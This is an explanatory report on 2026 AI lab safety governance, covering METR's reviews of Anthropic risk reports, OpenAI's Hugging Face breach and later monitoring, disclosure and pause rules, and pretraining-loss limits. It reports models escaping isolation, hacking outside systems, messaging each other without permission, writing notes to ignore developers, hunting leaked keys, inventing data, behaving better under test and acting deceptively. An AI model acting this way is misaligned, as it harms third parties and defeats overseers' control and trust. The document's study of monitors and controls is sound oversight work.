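In March 2026 METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It had received the first on 11 February and the revision on 3 March. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting arguments needed more experiments to be convincing. Its main concern was that the model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, and suspected there was more.

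METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. No such record exists for a model that only a company's own staff have used. By the time METR published these reviews, Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from that model as very low but higher than for its earlier models. In June Anthropic (2026) described the sabotage risk as "low" in the summary of its document on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then corrected this to "very low" to match the main text.

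Two months later the company raised its rating to "low", although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considered sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It covered the company's models up to 15 July, including some unreleased ones, and ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. On sabotage, the report first claimed that the models were unlikely to be good at acting harmfully in secret. It then considered how likely they were to have harmful aims, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them if they did.

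In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might be better at acting secretly than it believed, recognise tests more often than it had detected, or change suddenly as they became larger. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses mistakes that Anthropic disclosed, including a case where unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

METR had less material to work from than a year earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback, but did not change their conclusions.

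Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They thought the report was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, in which a model has aims that conflict with its developer's. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

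METR's overall verdict had therefore changed little in a year, but it had become considerably less confident in the evidence. In 2025 the models' limited ability was a fairly secure reason to think the risk was low, because Opus 4 often failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. By late 2026 the best public models could complete about half of the 27-hour tasks on METR's new tests, and the length of task they could manage at that rate was doubling every few months. A judgement that risk is low because models are not yet capable enough could be out of date before the next report, especially if ability jumps again.

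### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could not publish all its evidence because some would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic wanted outside evaluators to examine that evidence and share their conclusions, and hoped they would understand its systems almost as well as its own staff did. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

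Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new terms do not let Anthropic veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators needed expertise and tests that others could repeat, as well as access.

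Anthropic used its right to redact in METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers when they depended on missing evidence, and it did both. Readers therefore know which conclusions depend on the removed evidence, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

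## July to November 2026: accidents in testing and OpenAI's new reviews

OpenAI found that some of its unreleased models could already do more than its testing procedures allowed for. Three months later, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because of their limited abilities.

### The procedure before July

OpenAI had described its review procedures in May in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the EU. Under the framework, the company reviews its rules at least every twelve months. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety, preparedness, security, compliance and legal affairs, and the top executives may propose changes. OpenAI's lawyers manage the process, present important changes to a safety committee of the board, and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

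The company had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for accidents. A warning could come from automatic monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff would then decide whether the event counted as a safety incident, judge how severe it was and notify the appropriate teams. Those teams would contain the problem and look for its root cause. They would write up the lessons only "if needed", so a full post-incident review was optional.

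Any employee could therefore raise an alarm, but the published document did not specify who could halt a test, or what a worried employee could do if colleagues disagreed. It dealt mostly with OpenAI's released models. It covered internal models only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight, and most of its risk levels for that danger were still "exploratory". OpenAI relied on isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections to contain unreleased models.

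### Why OpenAI was late

In July 2026, models in internal testing reached and compromised outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An experimental model that OpenAI had not planned to release was mainly responsible.

The first known warning came about seven weeks before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw a model reach the internet and exchange messages with other models, both without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the models' activity made an internal service fail. The security team opened an incident the next day,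 made repairs and let the tests resume.

The leaders of that response did not know about the models' messages or realise how significant they were. They fixed the security weaknesses they had found, but by 8 July the models had got back onto the internet by another route. The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to its co-founder Thomas Wolf, cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI, and it had brought in the FBI before the two companies spoke. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company admitted its role on 21 July.

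The Decoder counted at least a week between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation, but the gap was nearly eight weeks counting from the sighting in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In May and early July, the people who had seen the strange behaviour were not those deciding how to respond. On 27 June, the alert reached staff who considered stopping the test, but they made the wrong decision. Better communication would help in cases like those in May and July, but the on-call staff in June needed a stricter rule about when to stop.

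Gaps in monitoring made both problems worse. Before the incident, OpenAI automatically monitored its models' written reasoning during many large training runs and most internal coding work, which it considered the riskiest activities, but not during the hacking tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

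The tests were risky partly because they were meant to show the most a model could do. Testers usually remove some safeguards for this purpose, since a refusal reveals little about a model's ability. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in the same test when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, though that setup might also make a model look less capable than it is. A company that removes safeguards for a test therefore needs stronger isolation and monitoring than for an ordinary product, but OpenAI's monitoring of these tests was weaker.

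The tasks also contributed to the problems. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some had no known solution. Models that could not make progress rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI now plans to train models to say that a task appears impossible, ask for clarification or stop safely.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports security experts' view that basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, attributed them to both inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. Both explanations fit the evidence. The models exploited previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI had tested, which suggests they were better at hacking than the designers had allowed for. But staff had noticed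 models reaching the internet in May, so by July the company could have known that its isolation could fail, even without a better forecast.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately and released their findings the same day, while the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Experts at the security research firm IANS thought the report left broader questions open, including what controls and governance the industry should adopt (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

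### Astra and the first pause

After the incident, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI was still doing this when it received worrying test results for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

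The finding affected research as well as release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "High" model before release, but for a "Critical" model it requires them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses in which the model could take actions.

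OpenAI acted when it had concluded only that it could not rule out the danger. Waiting would have left a possibly dangerous model running under weaker security. By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to receive that rating. The early precaution added more than three weeks of stronger protection, but we can't tell from one case how often such precautions would prove unnecessary.

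On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller experiments and collected more evidence about the models' behaviour.

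Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down" and that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks this misalignment may have been the main reason for the pause, ahead of the incident and the models' growing abilities. The company's announcement put more emphasis on the incident and Astra's hacking skill. The reason for the pause matters for deciding when to resume, because stronger isolation can limit a skilled model's access but does not make the model less misaligned.

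### The 30-minute rule

The same announcement described automatic detectors that check a model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding a problem. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

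Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they could let it continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. The change should help most when an alert is hard to interpret, as early signs of an unfamiliar problem often are.

The rule could also put staff under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. Suppose the monitors wrongly raise a top-priority alert on one run in 100,000, and the company makes a million runs a day. Staff would have to clear ten false alarms a day, with half an hour for each. If they got used to finding nothing wrong, they might dismiss a real warning too.

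OpenAI now requires this monitoring for training and tests in which models can use tools, if the models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors all work with tools. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, although the figure varies considerably between tasks. At 20%, a team with enough computing power for 1,200 unmonitored test runs can do about 1,000 monitored ones. Some competitors may be unwilling to use that much computing power on monitoring.

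OpenAI was using the monitoring and the 30-minute rule by late August. It was still writing clearer rules about when staff should escalate a concern, which teams had to respond, and who could stop a run or approve its restart. It also planned an automatic system that would eventually shut down runs in severe cases without waiting for a person.

OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI put it more mildly in its announcement, saying that a broader approach would build on the framework and extend beyond it.

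### Deadlines for disclosure

OpenAI made its next change after another incident became public: its AI agents had filled a German wiki with their own material. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about this for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European code that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases.

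OpenAI kept its promise on 16 September by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six more incidents. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to its own working notes to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model searched online for other people's leaked access keys, then invented financial data when it could not find the real figures.

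OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin dated the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before the announcement. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI discovered some of the incidents long after they happened, which would be another sign of how much its earlier monitoring had missed.

Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leaders if colleagues disagree.

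State laws cover fewer events and set shorter deadlines for some of them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | OpenAI's framework | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Misaligned behaviour, even if its importance is uncertain | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
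| Usual deadline | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The public | State officials | State officials |
| Legally binding | No | Yes | Yes |

Twelve business days are usually 16 calendar days or slightly more, so OpenAI's middle deadline is close to California's. New York's is much stricter. California also requires a developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

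OpenAI's framework covers more kinds of events than California's law, which defines critical incidents narrowly. The law's definition includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that uploads a spreadsheet to a public website without permission would almost certainly not qualify, although aviation investigators do study comparable near misses.

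The laws have an advantage over OpenAI's framework because officials can enforce them. Under the framework, OpenAI decides which track a case belongs to, can delay releasing details for legal or security reasons, and can change the rules. A company under commercial pressure could keep a damaging case in the slow track for a long time without breaking any promise.

None of these deadlines would have prevented the delay before the Hugging Face breach, because each depends on the company recognising that it has something to report. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alarm of 19 July, which would have met every usual deadline in the table. If it had recognised the problem in late May and reported it 15 days later, the report would have appeared in mid-June, about a month before the breach. But the May sighting had caused no known harm, so it probably did not trigger a legal duty. A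 voluntary rule that covers near misses could have led to an earlier warning if someone had flagged the sighting.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause began four days after OpenAI published its disclosure framework. The August pause had applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

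The second escape shows that the August repairs had not made OpenAI's isolation reliable. The company responded better than it had in early July, when staff repaired the affected service and resumed testing within days. This time it stopped other work until it had dealt with the cause, even though one model had gained only limited access.

During the pause, on 28 September, the company published early guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them for dangerous technologies such as nuclear power. In AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that companies develop ways to write and review such arguments, and share what they learned.

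OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea to training, before anyone decides to deploy a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities at each stage make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or power stations. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

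A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model will not damage outside systems during training. The rest is an argument for that claim, with evidence for each step. The argument might be that isolation will usually hold, and that monitors will catch most escapes if it does not. Suppose isolation fails on one run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed on one run in 1,000.

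But a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the figure rises to one in 200, five times the original estimate. A capability jump can therefore weaken several safeguards at once, so the estimate needs to include the model's assumed capability and a plan in case the model turns out to be stronger.

OpenAI had tested its isolation before July, so a safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests as reassuring evidence. It would still have been useful if a reviewer had asked what would happen when isolation failed. The answer was that the monitors were not running. Unless a review puts such questions to people who can delay the work, a safety case becomes a long description of decisions the company has already made.

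Also on 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o only after users complained, but it stopped this model before release because of internal tests. The decision probably had a commercial cost, which makes it stronger evidence that the review had changed than a new document would be. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

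The board can also stop a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models and had asked for more information many other times (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The campaign, which monitors OpenAI's non-profit obligations, called this limited evidence that the non-profit was trying to carry out its oversight role.

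### The dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

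The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control some information. Details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, and a company that cannot trust its staff with secrets may give outside evaluators less access. If the researchers shared material they had been clearly told to protect, the company could object without wanting to hide a danger. But an evaluator depends on employees to explain what the official documents leave out. If employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired, they may say less than the rules allow,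 and the evaluator will not know what is missing.

The September disclosure framework lets a dissatisfied employee go to senior leaders, but this is of little use if the employee's disagreement is with those leaders. California's law protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company about serious dangers, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A researcher who wants to warn METR about a problem therefore depends mainly on the employer's permission.

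In November OpenAI started to offer more formal access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. They could give staff a safer way to talk to evaluators, though some may remain cautious so soon after the dismissals.

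### Reviews from research to release

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out separate measures for research, use by staff and public release. A model must now pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. The May framework had concentrated on release, so the review before staff use a model fills an important gap.

At the research stage, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test this isolation for weaknesses. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also use a central system to stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors it closely.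 For public release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The company reports that the offline training, the central stop system and the reviews between stages are already working. The quality of its safety cases will be harder to judge, because a company can complete the document without answering the hardest questions.

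The 35-second limit on the final step matters less than the time taken to decide to stop, which was the slow part in the summer. Under the August targets, a serious alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff and another 30 minutes to resolve, so the whole process might last an hour. That is far shorter than the weeks that passed between May and July, but a fast model can do a lot in an hour. The automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision when a model reaches the internet, provided that the monitors detect the connection.

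## May to December 2026: measuring progress inside the labs

OpenAI's new reviews begin while a model is still in research, when few people outside the company can test it. Public measures of AI progress come later. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its own capabilities index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about charts Anthropic had just published, gives both scores. In the spring, Anthropic had estimated that the index was rising by about 29 points a year. At that pace, the model outsiders could test was about three months behind the internal one.

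Public tests provide even less evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark. They had clearly gained a skill that researchers need, but the score does not measure how much sooner a company finishes its next model. That depends on how its staff use the skill and what else holds them up. The evidence for this is inside the companies, and it matters for safety reviews because a model that speeds up research can bring forward its successor, leaving less time to prepare.

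### A staff survey under review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied largely on evidence the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, lists internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

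METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. Suppose a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all of them say no. Even if the company chose them at random, up to about 18% of its staff might still say yes (at 95% confidence). With 100 employees, the limit would be about 3%. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, a mistake that matters more in a small survey.

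The wording and the answer options were also at fault. If a survey allows only yes or no, an employee who thinks the model can do 60% of a junior researcher's job gives the same answer as one who thinks it can do 10%. The company could then miss most of the model's progress until the model could do nearly the whole job.

Even a large, well-worded survey would depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity, which METR had earlier found to be poor. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but their work had taken 19% longer.

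METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but a model could speed up research enough to be dangerous long before it could automate it fully.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But the evidence had accumulated too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

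METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes similar complaints about the later survey, in which staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. It asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. If Anthropic did not think the survey meant much, it could say so or stop publishing the result.

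### Work done and time saved

In September 2026 Anthropic examined three measures of its own research: how much of the work AI does, how people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A rise in AI's share of the work is a sign that research is being automated. The oversight measure helps show whether anyone would notice if the agents did something wrong, and the computing power measure helps show whether safety work is keeping up.

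OpenAI also published internal measurements that month, reporting that its agents did 3.1 agent-workdays of work for every human workday. In an accompanying essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

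By that count, a team of 100 people has agents doing 310 workdays of work each day, for a total of 410. It does not follow that the team's research goes 4.1 times as fast. If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon takes up most of the time:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes half of research time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, because people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results.

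The answer is sensitive to f, which is hard to measure. If coding took 57% of the time instead of half, the same eightfold gain would double the pace of research, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Staff may also give agents jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise the number of agent-workdays without speeding up development of the next model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

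The other approach is to measure how fast the models themselves are improving, then ask how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse data.

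METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own calculations in the spring had given similar ratios when it dated the change in pace to late 2025. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both analyses used the same index and many of the same models.

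Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

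AP (2026) summarised the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower because it concerned scores on well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely those scores reflect ability in ordinary work.

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

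These estimates put Anthropic close to its threshold of a doubled pace. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times.

Anthropic sounded more confident in its public risk report than in the private version. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration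 by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below the line, when its staff could not tell whether it was above or below. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

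All this is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. This division was one of the things Anthropic had chosen to measure in September, and outsiders still have only Anthropic's own account of the result.

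METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Loss as a measure of progress

On 22 November, less than three weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. Labs rarely share this kind of internal figure. Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss to agree on safety standards.

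A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

When loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. A perplexity of 6.7 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely text takes less space to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that much of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

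Loss has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It sums up broad ability in one number and does not saturate as easily. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall can be a sign of new abilities that nobody has thought to test.

However, a model with lower perplexity can still get more answers wrong. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time, so it gets all ten right, and its loss is 0.60. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions but only 30% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, yet its loss is 0.13. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind, that if a model becomes more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate, choosing by perplexity may pick out the wrong model.

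OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

Capabilities indices did not show an acceleration of that size over the same period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but almost entirely through later training and the move to reasoning models, so someone watching only the loss curve would have seen little progress.

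The size of the recent change is also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its sample of text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for that.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's internal models will enter that range in about two and a half months and fall below it after four. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, reaching it would have taken nearly a year and a half. The projection is weak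 because it fits a straight line to less than a year of results, but it explains why Pachocki wants rules soon.

He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects that method and other ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as loss falls, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate these models, and to test each other's safety cases before anyone uses them.

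The milestone is the least certain part of the plan. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If so, a limit at 0.70 might come too late for one dangerous skill and needlessly early for another. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman added that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

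Davidmanheim's own objection was about fairness. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 1.0 and about 0.72, and the second looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that this was easy to correct. The arithmetic is, since developers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. But developers would still have to agree on which text to use, because a model that has seen more computer code will predict OpenAI's codebase better.

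### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own loss figures, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, praised Pachocki's disclosure and responded "in kind". He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

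First, loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as reported by 机器之心, include several models with almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
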